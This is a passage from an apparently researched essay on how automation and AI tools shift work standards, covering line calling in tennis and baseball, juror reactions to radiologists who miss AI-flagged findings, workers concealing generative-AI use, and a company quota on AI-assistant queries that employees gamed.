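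### The end of most line judges

Cameras have since taken over nearly all line calls at the top of the sport. Electronic line calling, in which the system makes every call immediately, was first tried at a Milan tournament in 2017 and spread during the Covid-19 pandemic, according to RNZ (2025). The Australian Open adopted it in 2021, the US Open a year later, and the men's tour at all its events in 2025. Front Office Sports' *Wimbledon to Replace Line Judges With Electronic Line Calling* reports that Wimbledon's switch that year ended a 147-year tradition and eliminated 300 jobs.

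The French Open kept its line judges for 2026, partly because on clay the ball leaves a mark that the chair umpire can inspect. In the early years of challenges, officials worried that Hawk-Eye's calls might not match the mark. Another reason is that the French federation runs a large training system, and 284 of the 404 officials at the 2025 tournament came from French leagues. The federation wants to keep line judges as long as possible, but told Sky Sports it might have to reconsider if players unanimously refused to play without electronic line calling.

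Once organisers trusted the cameras to make every call, line judges had no way of adjusting their own calls to keep the job.

### Baseball's movable strike zone

Major League Baseball stopped short of full automation. Since the 2026 season, umpires have judged each pitch first, and the batter, pitcher or catcher can appeal to the camera system. *Inside Baseball* (2026) describes seven years of trials that began in 2019 and a 2024 survey in which 47 percent of fans preferred a challenge system, 30 percent preferred human umpires alone and 23 percent wanted the machine to make every call.

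When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls a strike if the ball passed through the strike zone, an area above home plate, and otherwise a ball. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, analysed 4.1 million such calls from 2015 to August 2026. They also studied 8,447 challenges from the 2026 season. Players won 54 percent of these challenges, based on camera measurements.

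In 2026, the strike zone that umpires applied shrank toward the machine's by more than the trend of earlier seasons would predict. For the most common type of fastball, umpires called strikes on an average of 42 percent of pitches just outside the machine's zone from 2015 to 2025, but on only 25 percent in 2026. The rate of the opposite mistake, calling a ball on a pitch just inside the zone, stayed at about 15 percent for these fastballs but rose from 13 to 18 percent for changeups, a slower pitch.

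The umpires seem to have moved the line they were applying without getting better at seeing where pitches went, since better perception should have reduced both kinds of mistake by more than the trend. Lee and colleagues also found that after the cameras overturned a call, umpires tended to adjust their judgments near the same edge of the zone for the rest of that game. They found no sign of the adjustment at the start of the umpires' next game.

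The league changed its definition of the strike zone when it introduced challenges, and both changes applied to every umpire. Many of the earlier "mistakes" were reasonable calls under the zone that umpires applied at the time. So the figures show that umpires moved toward the machine's standard, but they don't separate the effect of the new definition from the effect of fearing a public reversal.

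Early versions of the machine's standard followed the written rulebook closely and produced calls that players found strange, so the league adjusted the zone to fit how umpires had been calling it. A machine benchmark can look like a neutral measurement and still contain people's choices about how the job should be done.

### What jurors think when the AI was right

A line judge can be overruled within seconds, but a radiologist may be challenged years later, in court, if a patient sues over something that an AI system flagged and she missed. In a study published in *NEJM AI* in May 2025, Bernstein, Baird and colleagues at Brown University tested how jurors might react by giving 1,334 American adults short descriptions of a malpractice case in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers varied what the AI had found and what participants knew about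 its errors.

The table gives the share of mock jurors who found the radiologist liable. The exact figures come from a summary by AZmed, which sells AI software for radiology, and the approximate one comes from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

| What jurors read about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| It missed the abnormality too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
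| It flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It flagged the abnormality, and half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | |
| It missed the abnormality too, with the error rate of its "clear" results | About 33% | |

The radiologist missed the same brain bleed in every version of that case, but the AI's flag alone raised the share of jurors who blamed her by 23 percentage points. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty". Jurors may take the flag as evidence that the bleed could have been found. Without it, they have to imagine how hard the scan was to read.

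Telling jurors that half of the AI's flags were false alarms eliminated the penalty. A radiologist who disagrees with such a system is right half the time, so jurors had grounds to see her decision as reasonable.

The same group then tested whether the way the radiologist worked affected jurors' judgments. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes an experiment in which 282 people, acting as jurors, read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient was given t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that is dangerous to someone with a bleed, and suffered irreversible brain damage. Penn State reports that jurors were almost 50 percent more likely to side with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan only once,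 after the AI flagged it, than if she had read it twice.

So jurors judged her partly by how much care she visibly took, even though the second reading made no difference to the patient. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading twice takes longer and that each practice must decide whether the lower legal risk is worth it. A hospital that bought the AI to save time would lose some of that saving by reading twice.

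Participants in these experiments judged written summaries, whereas a real jury hears expert witnesses from both sides and deliberates. Most malpractice cases never reach a jury. The experiments are therefore better evidence that an AI's flag changes how people judge a radiologist's missed finding than of how often real radiologists would lose a lawsuit.

### Could a machine's accuracy become the standard of care?

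In American malpractice law, a doctor is liable for harm caused by falling below the standard of care, which usually means what a competent doctor in the same specialty would have done. That standard changes as ordinary practice does. If most radiologists use an AI system and look again at whatever it flags, a radiologist who ignores a flag, or doesn't use the system, departs from ordinary practice.

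A court can also set the standard above ordinary practice. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington State's Supreme Court held eye doctors liable for not giving a 32-year-old woman a simple glaucoma test, although the profession didn't routinely test anyone under 40. The court reasoned that the test was cheap and harmless and could have saved her sight. Few courts have followed it, but a lawyer could make the same argument about software that costs little to run and finds bleeds that people miss.

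Under either route, the standard would be a competent radiologist with the machine's result in front of her, not one who is as accurate as the machine when working alone. But if jurors reason as they did in the experiments, the difference may not help a radiologist much. Once the AI has found the bleed, they would reach the same verdict whether they thought she should have taken the flag seriously or should have seen what the AI saw.

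Radiologists might then report anything the AI flags, even when they disagree. Suppose a system flags 40 of every 1,000 scans and half of those patients have a bleed. A radiologist who accepts every flag will never lose a lawsuit for overriding one, but will wrongly report 20 people as bleeding. Some of them will only have another scan and a night of worry, but a patient with a clot could miss t-PA treatment that would have helped.

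Radiologists do seem to accept more false alarms to avoid missing cases. Almog and colleagues cite a study by Chan, Gentzkow and Yu in which less skilled radiologists were more likely to diagnose pneumonia in healthy patients, because a false alarm is less serious than a missed case. That is good reason to take false alarms seriously, but it is not evidence that AI has caused any. The mock-juror experiments did not measure how radiologists behave.

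Courts could address the fear of over-calling by telling jurors the AI's error rates. This worked in the experiment, where the disclosed false-alarm rate was 50 percent. But if only 5 percent of a system's flags were false alarms, jurors would learn that the radiologist had overridden a flag with a 95 percent chance of being right. Disclosure would protect her least when the AI is most accurate, which is also when overriding it is most likely to be a mistake.

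A second reply is that a careful process should protect the radiologist. She can read the scan before and after seeing the AI's result and record why she disagreed with it. Jurors would then have something to judge besides the outcome, so her defense for rejecting a flag wouldn't depend entirely on being right. This only works if her employer gives her the time. A radiologist with a quota of scans per hour may find it quicker to agree with the machine than to explain why she disagrees.

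### What people could change, and what counts as a ratchet

The people in the robot experiment could do less, and some did, because stopping early only slightly reduced their chance of winning a small prize. Roy's drillers could also stop work at $1.25 an hour. But officials and radiologists must judge every close ball and every scan, so they can change only how much care they take and which mistake they risk when they aren't sure.

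None of the tennis or robot cases is a ratchet in the strict sense. The experimenters set the robot's speed at random, and Hawk-Eye's precision comes from its cameras. Corgnet and colleagues did base their program on the average performance of earlier human participants, so if those people had worked more slowly, the program would have too. But the participants had no reason to expect this, and the program's speed was never anyone's target. Baseball's strike zone also came partly from human practice, but the league copied where umpires drew the line rather than raising a standard because they had met it.

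The standard of care is closer to a real ratchet. If radiologists with AI catch more bleeds, catching them becomes ordinary practice, and courts then expect it of every radiologist. But a radiologist could hold back only by missing bleeds on purpose. A profession that wanted to keep the standard low could more easily delay adopting the software, but *Helling* suggests that a court need not wait for the profession to adopt it.

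Over-calling could also raise the standard by making the AI look more accurate than it is. Suppose a system flags 100 scans, 50 of which show a real bleed, and the hospital counts a flag as correct whenever the radiologist agrees with it. Careful radiologists reject the 50 false alarms, and the hospital records a false-alarm rate of 50 percent. If fear of lawsuits leads them to accept 30 of those false alarms, the recorded rate falls to 20 percent, although the software hasn't changed. When the next radiologist is sued for overriding a correct flag, jurors will hear that the AI is right four times out of five. Nobody has shown that this happens, and a hospital can prevent it by checking the flags against later scans or surgery instead of the radiologist's own report.

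## Office and software work after generative AI: higher expectations and hidden use

Unlike a radiologist, who can't stop a hospital from recording what its AI flagged, an office worker who drafts a report with a chatbot can often decide whether anyone finds out and how much of the saved time to keep for herself. This matters if managers respond to faster work by expecting more. Whether expectations have risen since generative AI arrived is a separate question from whether workers hide their use of it, and the evidence on each is of a different kind.

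### Eight months at a technology company

The most detailed account of growing workloads comes from Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, who described their unfinished research in *Harvard Business Review* in 2026. They studied an American technology company with about 200 employees. According to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, they observed the company's work two days a week from April to December 2025 and interviewed about forty people, including engineers and designers.

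In an interview with Laura Counts for the university's business school, Ye said employees took on work that a colleague would once have done, or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so the natural pauses in the day disappeared. They also worked on several tasks at once, leaving an AI system running in the background while they reviewed code or sat in a meeting.

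Much of this was self-imposed, at least at first. Gizmodo points out that the company offered AI tools but didn't require anyone to use them, and the researchers wrote that people often worked more hours without being asked. Ye thinks such extra effort can gradually become the standard, and people must then take on still more to keep up with rising expectations.

That would be a ratchet effect with no one setting the rate. But Ye described it only as something that can happen, and the published accounts include no measure of expectations before and after. The employees also did not hold back effort, much like the new warehouse pickers.

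The study had no comparison company without AI tools, so ordinary deadlines or growth could explain some of the longer days. It is good evidence of how work can become heavier, but weak evidence of how often this happens. Ye suggests remedies including short pauses before major decisions and handling non-urgent AI output in batches. These might make the day more bearable, but they wouldn't stop a manager from expecting more output.

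### Have working hours grown?

In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) studied working hours using one-day diaries that about 124,000 Americans outside the technology sector kept for a government survey between 2004 and 2023. They scored each occupation's exposure to AI by comparing descriptions of its tasks with the text of AI patents. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, work time in an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure rose by 3.75 hours a week relative to one at the 25th percentile. Over the whole period, higher exposure was associated with 2.25 extra hours.

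The first figure seems too large to be an effect of people using AI. It is about 9 percent of a 40-hour week, and the diaries end in 2023. Even in the third quarter of 2024, workers were using generative AI during only 4.1 percent of all work hours, according to survey estimates on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog. Workers in exposed occupations surely used it more than average, but the diaries don't record AI use, and other changes in 2023 may also have lengthened these workers' hours.

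Some of the patterns fit the economics of the ratchet. Hours grew most where a few employers dominated local hiring and workers had less chance of a better offer elsewhere. They also grew more in industries where firms compete hard for customers, which leaves firms less of any gain to share with their staff. Among jobs that people could do from home, those more exposed to AI monitoring had larger increases in hours after the move to remote work in 2020.

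ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring employees, analysed the computer logs of 163,638 people at 1,111 organisations from January 2023 to December 2025. According to TechIntelPro's *ActivTrak 2026 Report* (2026), the average workday became 2 percent shorter, or about ten minutes in an eight-hour day, but weekend work rose by more than 40 percent and multitasking by 12 percent. These are changes over time across all employees, so they can't show what AI contributed.

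A later ActivTrak analysis, of 9,140 knowledge workers, did compare AI users with non-users. Tech Times' *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) reports that the users' workdays spanned up to 90 more minutes. The span presumably runs from the day's first activity to its last, so one prompt sent after dinner could add hours to it. People with too much to do may also be the most likely to turn to AI.

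Two other studies found little sign of extra work. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) examined workers who were given access to Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Those who used it in at least half of the weeks spent over 3.5 fewer hours a week on email. They didn't write noticeably more documents, which suggests they hadn't taken on new duties. The paper also cites research by Humlum and Vestergaard, who found no measurable effect of chatbots on hours or earnings. Overall, the data on hours don't establish that AI has lengthened the working week.

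### What workers say about expectations

Employers can demand more work in the same hours, and the main evidence on this comes from surveys. Owl Labs, which sells technology for hybrid working, surveyed 2,014 full-time employees in the United Kingdom in 2026. Business Quarter's *AI workloads intensify pressure across hybrid workplaces* (2026) reports that 57 percent said AI had increased how much they were expected to complete in a day. In Hubstaff's American poll, according to EconoTimes, 46 percent of AI users reported higher expectations and 5 percent reported lower ones, which leaves about half who reported neither.

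Both companies sell products to employers worried about productivity, and Hubstaff didn't weight its results to match the workforce. Still, the answers point the same way in two countries. They are good evidence that many people feel more pressure, and at least some of these people are probably right about their own managers.

Like the Hubstaff poll, the Owl Labs survey can't show whether employers were reacting to output they had seen. The survey's "expectations" could also include those of clients or the workers themselves. Neither company measured output or compared targets before and after AI.

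### Employers who treat AI output as the baseline

A few employers have announced that they now judge work against what AI can do. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told teams to show why AI couldn't do a job before they asked for more staff. Luis von Ahn of the language-learning company Duolingo announced a similar rule the same month.

A hiring rule like this can create a ratchet even if nobody's individual target changes. Suppose two teams each want a new colleague. One has openly used AI to raise its output from 100 cases a week to 150, while the other has stayed at 100 and says it is overstretched. The first team's gain is evidence that it can handle more work without hiring, so it would have had a stronger case if it had revealed less of that gain.

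The rule also requires the team to prove that something can't be done with tools that improve every few months. A request that would have succeeded in spring may fail in autumn because a new model has come out, and workers can't prevent this by holding back.

At a Meta staff meeting in July 2026, an employee asked whether gains from AI could allow the company to bring back "Meta Days", a few extra days off that it had cancelled. *Meta's CTO told employees to stop asking for more time off* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, called the question "very dumb" and said he hoped people would use extra time to "do even more and cooler stuff" for users. He later apologised for being too harsh with the employee.

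Bosworth announced no new target, but an employee at that meeting who had found a way to save five hours a week would have learned that she was unlikely to keep any of that time if she told her manager. Meta had also cut 8,000 jobs in May, so she might have worried that her manager would conclude her job could be cut too.

TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026) summarises BBC interviews in which some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said that major development pushes could last for weeks and take more than 90 hours a week. A former technical employee of OpenAI worked at least 70 hours most weeks. OpenAI had meanwhile encouraged other companies to try a four-day week. Workers said that AI tools hadn't reduced what their employers expected of them, and that in many cases they had to produce more.

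These firms are racing each other to release products, which would mean long hours with or without AI assistance. Amin Shali, who left Google in May, gave a different explanation. He said Google had moved computing resources to AI projects, which made other systems fail more often, and engineers stayed up at night to repair them. The interviews are vivid but few, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic answered the BBC's questions. Showing a ratchet would require a team's old target, its output with AI and its new target, and none of these accounts includes all three.

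### Hiding the tool and hiding the time

Workers can hide that they used AI or how much time it saved them, and they often hide both. But a programmer might use an AI assistant in full view of colleagues, finish on Tuesday and hand in the work on Friday. A consultant might hand in her report as soon as she finishes it and let her manager believe she wrote every word.

The greater risk for the consultant is that she and others will face tighter deadlines. Her manager will credit the speed to her ability and may expect it from colleagues who don't have the tool, much as happened after Stakhanov's record.

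Workplace interviews in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) show how such misunderstandings arise. One data analyst had assumed that only junior staff used AI and that his boss produced high-level reports "from his head". He was surprised to learn that his boss used it too. The paper argues that when people remove the signs of AI from their work, colleagues lose the chance to learn from them. Another participant, however, made no secret of using ChatGPT and worked with his device connected to a big screen.

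Freelancers have particular reasons to hide their use of AI, because they depend on public ratings for their next job and one client's suspicion can lose them work. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) reviews earlier research in which people often judged work more harshly if they thought AI had produced it, partly because they take effort as a sign of quality. This hurt novices more than established professionals, who could sometimes present their use of AI as sophisticated.

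Most workers who use AI have only a modest amount of saved time to hide. The FRED Blog estimates that AI saved 2.2 percent of all American work hours in the second quarter of 2026. Since 39.2 percent of workers had used AI in the previous week, that is a little over two hours per user in a 40-hour week. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports similar savings for March, when a quarter of users said they had saved less than an hour and 31 percent said one to two hours. All of these figures are based on workers' own estimates.

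In the Hubstaff poll, 39 percent of users said they finished work earlier because of AI, while 26 percent put the saved time into additional tasks. The published results don't show whether managers knew, so those who finished early may not have been hiding it. Hubstaff's chief executive, Jared Brown, said most organisations "aren't capturing" the saved time as capacity and suggested that employers use the findings in planning for 2027. His comments would give employees who read them a reason to be vaguer about saved time in the next survey.

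### An experiment on being seen to use AI

Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested whether people use AI less when an evaluator can see them using it. Almog, who also worked on the tennis study, hired 450 American freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork to each sort 50 blurred pictures into 16 categories, such as bears, bicycles and clocks. After choosing an answer, the workers saw an AI system's answer and could switch to it if the two differed. They knew the AI was right 85 percent of the time.

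The job paid $10. Workers knew that 30 percent of them would get a second session at $20, and that a human-resources specialist's assessment would guide the choice. A third knew the specialist would see only their final accuracy, while the rest knew the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told everyone that the specialist had instructions to favour whoever was likely to be most accurate at the same AI-assisted task, so using the AI well should have improved a worker's chances.

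| Outcome | AI use private | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, share of all pictures | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| First answers that were correct | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Final answers that were correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who beat the AI's own accuracy | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Workers whose AI use was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were not reliably better. These workers also refused more of the AI's recommendations, but they did about as well as if they had picked the extra refusals at random. When Almog randomly cancelled 14 percent of the switches in the private group's records, that group's average gain from the AI fell to 20.4 percentage points, almost exactly the gain in the visible group.

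Fellow workers did penalize reliance on the AI. Almog later asked 93 of the rehired workers to score other people's records, with money at stake for picking accurate partners. On average, they added one point for each percentage point of accuracy and subtracted 0.36 points for each percentage point of reliance on the AI. By those weights, the visible group gained about 1.5 points by relying less on the AI and lost 2.7 through lower accuracy. Their caution would have lowered their scores overall, unless the specialist disliked AI use much more than these raters did.

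To find out what workers feared, Almog let them choose whether their public feedback on Upwork would emphasise their effort, skill or confidence in their own judgment. Confidence was chosen by 11.9 percent of the private group and 25.8 percent of the visible group, who also expected the feedback to show whether they had relied on AI more than average. Almog concludes that people worry heavy use of AI makes them look unsure of their own judgment.

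This part of the evidence is weaker than the rest. The visible group had just read a reminder that heavy reliance on AI might concern future employers, which could have prompted the worry, and they had only three traits to choose from. The main result doesn't depend on this evidence, and that result persisted because telling workers that the specialist already knew about their strong records did not change their behavior.

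### Four reasons for concealment

Almog's experiment is strong evidence that some workers limit their use of AI to avoid seeming less able. It doesn't test whether they also fear higher targets, because they had no target and received a fixed payment for 50 pictures, however long they took. The AI was also an image classifier that showed its answer only after workers had given their own, so it could save them little or no time. Someone writing reports with a chatbot has more saved time to hide.

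Fear of higher targets is therefore a plausible motive for hiding AI use, but the evidence for it is only indirect. Many workers believe that AI has raised expectations, and an executive like Bosworth gives them reason to think that any saved time they report will be filled with more work. A direct test would resemble the warehouse trial. An employer could tell a random half of its staff that time saved with AI will count toward next quarter's targets, promise the other half that it won't, and compare how much time each group reports saving.

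Fear of losing one's job is common, but it is harder to show that this fear leads workers to hide their AI use. In the Owl Labs survey, 39 percent were concerned that AI could make their role obsolete. A worker with this concern might hide how much of her job a chatbot can do, or she might advertise her AI skills, which 60 percent thought would help them win promotion. The experiment doesn't cleanly separate fear of losing work from fear of seeming less able. The freelancers' first answers were right about 55 percent of the time and the AI's 85 percent, so anyone who always switched to the AI's answer would have shown that she added nothing. Freelancers who wanted to appear confident may partly have wanted to show that they were still needed.

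Some people hide their AI use because they are breaking a rule. In the Owl Labs survey, 26 percent of users had tools that their employer hadn't officially approved. These users have a reason for secrecy even if the tools save them no time. An employer could remove that reason by approving the tools, but workers who feared a higher target would still hide the time they saved. The same survey found that 59 percent of employees believed their employer monitored them, most often through logins, meeting attendance or mouse movements. If a worker kept using the mouse, none of these methods would reveal that a report took one hour instead of three.

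### When good-enough work becomes cheap

Hidden use of AI can also lead an employer to lower its standards. In *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) model a firm that can see results but not effort. In the model, careful work always succeeds and quick work sometimes does. Their crucial assumption is that AI makes both easier but helps more with quick work, because a chatbot can produce a passable draft in seconds, while checking it still takes care.

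Suppose a correct report is worth $100 to the firm. Careful work always produces one and costs the worker $30 in effort. Quick work costs her $14 and produces a correct report 60 percent of the time. If the firm pays $40 for each correct report and nothing for a faulty one, she nets $10 from careful work and, on average, $10 from quick work ($24 in pay minus $14 in effort), so $40 is just enough to make careful work worth choosing. The firm keeps $60. If it instead paid a flat $14 and accepted quick work, it would keep only $46 on average.

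AI now cuts the worker's cost of careful work to $28 and of quick work to $4. At the old price, she would clear $12 from careful work and $20 from quick work, so she switches to quick work. To get careful work again, the firm would have to pay $60 for each correct report, which would leave it with $40. Paying a flat $4 for quick work leaves it with $56, so it does that. The firm is $4 worse off than before, the worker has lost the $10 she used to clear, and four in ten reports are wrong.

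Fahn and colleagues call the first arrangement a good job and the second a bad one. In their model, AI can turn good jobs into bad ones but never the reverse. The firm in the example would prefer that AI had never arrived. But it can't easily stop the worker from secretly using a chatbot, and she gains by doing so because her pay stays the same. Fahn and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which only about 40 percent of firms had bought official subscriptions to AI chatbots, while employees' use of personal tools was far more widespread.

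Other job offers can protect the worker. If another job would leave her $20 ahead, the firm would have to pay her $24 even for quick work and would keep only $36. It would do better to pay her $60 for careful work and keep $40, which would leave her $32 ahead.

This danger differs from the ratchet. Good results are now weaker evidence of a worker's effort, so the employer stops paying for care instead of raising the standard. The model also gives a reason to doubt that rising expectations always mean better work, since a manager might ask for twice as many reports and accept more mistakes in each. But the model is theoretical, and its conclusion depends on its assumption about effort. If AI made careful checking easier to a greater degree than quick drafting, the firm could get the same care for less money than before.

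Some workers already seem to be dealing with the results of hasty AI use. In the Hubstaff poll, 53 percent of AI users said that at least once a month they received AI-assisted work that needed substantial correction, and 45 percent said they spent an hour or more each week reviewing or fixing such work. An employer who counts the reports a worker finishes, but not the time colleagues spend correcting them, will overestimate how much time AI saves and may set a target that depends on those uncounted hours.

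### Exhaustion, enjoyment and who keeps the time

People at the technology company spoke of momentum and new abilities when they described working with AI from moment to moment, but when they reflected on their work as a whole, some said they felt busier, more stretched or less able to disconnect. This contrast surprised Ye most. She expects constant switching and too little rest to eventually lead to poorer judgment and more errors, but the published accounts include no measurements of either.

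Workers report both benefits and strain. BCG (2026), a consulting firm that advises companies on AI, surveyed 11,749 workers. Among regular AI users, 67 percent said AI had improved their job satisfaction and 41 percent reported a greater mental load, so some must have reported both. In the Owl Labs survey, 35 percent of employees said their work-related stress had risen over the past year and 37 percent felt disengaged, most often because of burnout, but Owl Labs didn't establish that AI was the cause. In an Oakland nonprofit's survey that did ask about AI, technology workers linked it to more work and more stress, according to KQED's *AI Is Making Tech Workers ‘Anxious and Overworked,’ New Report Says* (2026).

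The best evidence that workers keep some of the time AI saves them comes from South Korea. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) reports a mid-2025 survey of a representative sample of 5,512 workers, which the two economists conducted for their employer, the Bank of Korea. People who had used generative AI in the previous week reported that it cut their working time by an average of 3.8 percent. About half had saved essentially no time, while a few had saved more than 20 percent.

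Suh and Oh also asked people to rate their current output against a score of 100 for the time before AI. The correlation between time saved and reported increases in output was almost exactly zero. The researchers conclude that workers took the gains mainly as leisure on the job, but their own figures make "mainly" doubtful. The share of time at work that users spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week, whereas a 3.8 percent cut in active work would free well over an hour. Workers may have used some of the remaining time to leave earlier.

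Workers were happier when AI saved them time, even after Suh and Oh controlled for changes in output. The effect was modest, at about 0.4 points more improvement in job satisfaction, on a scale from minus five to plus five, for someone who saved 10 percent of her working time than for someone who saved none. People who already liked their jobs may have judged AI's effects on them more generously.

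Many employers don't seem to have decided what should happen to the saved time. In the BCG survey, 42 percent of frontline employees who regularly used AI claimed to save a full day or more each week, far more time than the Korean or American averages. Yet according to slides BCG (2026) published with the results, 66 percent had little or no guidance on how to use that time, which leaves the decision to workers until a manager gives them guidance.

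Suh and Oh suggest that Korean workers could keep the time AI saved them because their output quotas were often fixed or slow to change. They add that turning that time into higher output will probably require new incentives, such as performance pay. This may be sound advice for a country that wants faster growth, but if employers base new quotas on what people produce with AI, workers who now take an extra half-hour of rest will have a reason to hide it.

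## A company quota on AI queries

Office workers may gain by hiding how much they use AI, but a Chinese medical-device company gave its employees a reason to exaggerate it by threatening to fine those who didn't send its AI assistant enough queries. For *When Less Is More*, Jie Gong and four colleagues at the University of Hong Kong obtained the text and time of every query, so they could see what people typed to reach the quota.

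The company opened the assistant to its office, sales and research staff on March 1, 2025. The assistant searches internal documents and customer records, and a salesperson could use it to prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60. Only 14.8 percent of employees tried it in the first month. On March 31 the chief executive's office ordered about 5,000 people to each send at least 200 queries a month, or nine or ten every working day. Anyone who fell short once would get a warning, and anyone who fell short again would lose 200 yuan, about 2 percent of average monthly pay.

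By the end of June, after three months of a compulsory quota, 59 percent had used the assistant at least once. That is a large increase, but four in ten had still never sent a query. The quota began everywhere at once, so nobody can say how many people would have tried the assistant without it.

### Signs of gaming

Among employees who used the assistant at all in a given month, 12 percent sent exactly 200 queries, and 95 percent sent no more than 220. People who used it only when it helped would have had no reason to stop at a round number. Employees also left many of their queries until late in the month. Each working day in the first half accounted for about 3 percent of the month's total, compared with 7 or 8 percent for each of the last few days.

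The researchers then measured how many queries were repeated or unrelated to work. They counted a query as repeated if it exactly matched one the same person had sent earlier that month. A language model, given each person's job, classified queries as work-related or off-task. Three people checked a random sample of 1,000 queries, and the model's labels usually matched the majority's. Under the 200-query quota, 31 percent of queries were repeated or off-task. The off-task queries included a request for a groom's wedding speech and a question about whether an air fryer destroys the omega-3 in fish.

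This figure is only a rough measure of gaming. Some people repeat a question because the first answer was poor, and some would have asked about the fish without any quota. The figure could also miss gaming, because the repetition test didn't catch a repeated question with one word changed, and a question about the company's products counted as work even if the employee had no use for the answer.

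### Halving the quota

Branches told headquarters that employees found 200 queries a month time-consuming and hard to produce. In July headquarters lowered the quota to 100 in a memo that some branches took as only a guideline. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched that month, eight switched later in the year, and 15 still enforced the old quota at the end of December.

This confusion let the researchers compare branches that switched with branches that didn't. Suppose average use falls from 90 queries to 60 in a branch that switches, and from 90 to 85 over the same months in branches that don't. Something other than the quota presumably caused a drop of 5 everywhere, so the researchers would attribute the other 25 to the lower quota. The method allows for branches that always use AI more than others, and for events that affect the whole company. It assumes that without the switch,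 use would have changed by the same amount in both groups.

That assumption would fail if, for example, some branches got better managers in July who acted on the memo and also improved other things. The researchers found no sign of this. AI use had followed similar trends in both groups, and neither a branch's size nor its earlier AI use predicted when it would switch. With so few branches, these checks could miss a moderate difference. Before the change, branches that switched averaged 88 queries per employee a month and the others 67, a gap that could be due to chance. People in the remaining branches might also have heard about the lower quota and sent fewer queries, but many kept sending about 200.

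The table shows the estimated effect of the lower quota. The middle column covers people who sent between 180 and 220 queries in at least one month under the old quota.

| Change in monthly queries per employee | Everyone | People who had been near 200 | Other employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 | −59.3 | +1.4 |
| Repeated or off-task | −26.0 | −39.3 | −12.9 |
| Work-related and not repeated | −2.7 | −20.0 | +14.3 |

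Total use fell by 30 percent, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90 percent of the decline. That share is uncertain because it dropped to 73 percent when the researchers allowed each branch to follow its own trend. Queries about a specific product and a specific customer or problem, which the model scored highest for relevance, rose by 11.5 a month.

Among people who had been near 200 queries, a third of the queries that disappeared looked like real work. Some of these may have been useful and others written on a work topic only to meet the quota. Part of the difference between the two groups may also come from how the researchers picked them, since people chosen because they had a busy month tend to do less later.

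The lower quota didn't end the gaming. Repeated or off-task queries still made up 18 percent of the total, and 11 percent of active users now sent exactly 100 queries.

### Did sales rise by 7 percent?

The researchers could measure individual results only for sales staff. After a branch switched, its salespeople's monthly sales rose by 7 percent relative to those of salespeople at branches that still enforced the old quota.

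The data cover more than 500 salespeople, but they worked in eight branches, and the quota changed for a whole branch at a time. If a large new hospital opened near one branch, everyone there might sell more at once. Using a method designed for small numbers of groups, the researchers put the increase between about 1 and 14 percent. Dropping any one branch hardly changed the estimate. The increase is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though such methods are less reliable with only eight groups.

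The size of the increase is harder to believe than its direction. Salespeople sent about 28 fewer repeated or off-task queries a month after the switch. If each had taken two minutes, they saved a little under an hour a month, or about half a percent of their working time. The effect predicted from the sales records is similarly small. Each repeated or off-task query was associated with 0.025 percent lower sales, so 28 fewer would predict a rise of 0.7 percent, a tenth of the estimated increase.

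The effect could be larger if the quota took up time at the end of the month, when people were trying to close sales, or if the threat of fines had made them less happy with the job. The data can't separate these explanations. The evidence that halving the quota didn't harm sales is much stronger than the evidence that it raised them by 7 percent.

### Rewarding one task among several

A salesperson has to look after customers as well as use the assistant, so a quota that counts only queries is risky. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that rewarding one task makes people work harder at it but draws their attention away from their other tasks. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking to concentrate on the basic skills tested.

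Suppose a saleswoman has a free hour. Each minute she spends with customers earns the company $2. A new query takes two minutes to write. The first ten are worth $8 each because they help her prepare, and any after that are worth nothing. She can also paste in an old query, which takes half a minute and is worth nothing.

| How she spends the hour | Queries counted | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|
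| Customers only | 0 | $120 |
| Ten useful queries, then customers | 10 | $160 |
| Twenty queries written in full, then customers | 20 | $120 |
| Ten useful queries and ten pasted, then customers | 20 | $150 |
| Twenty pasted queries, then customers | 20 | $100 |

A quota of 20 rules out the best use of her hour, and a manager who sees only the count can't tell the last three rows apart. In this example, gaming the quota can even reduce its harm. If she pastes the ten pointless queries instead of writing them, she gets back to her customers sooner and the company is $30 better off. But if she pastes all 20, the company is worse off than with no quota.

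In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, when an employer can measure one task perfectly and the other not at all, the best reward for the measured task is:

reward = value of one more unit − (value of a unit of the other task × units displaced)

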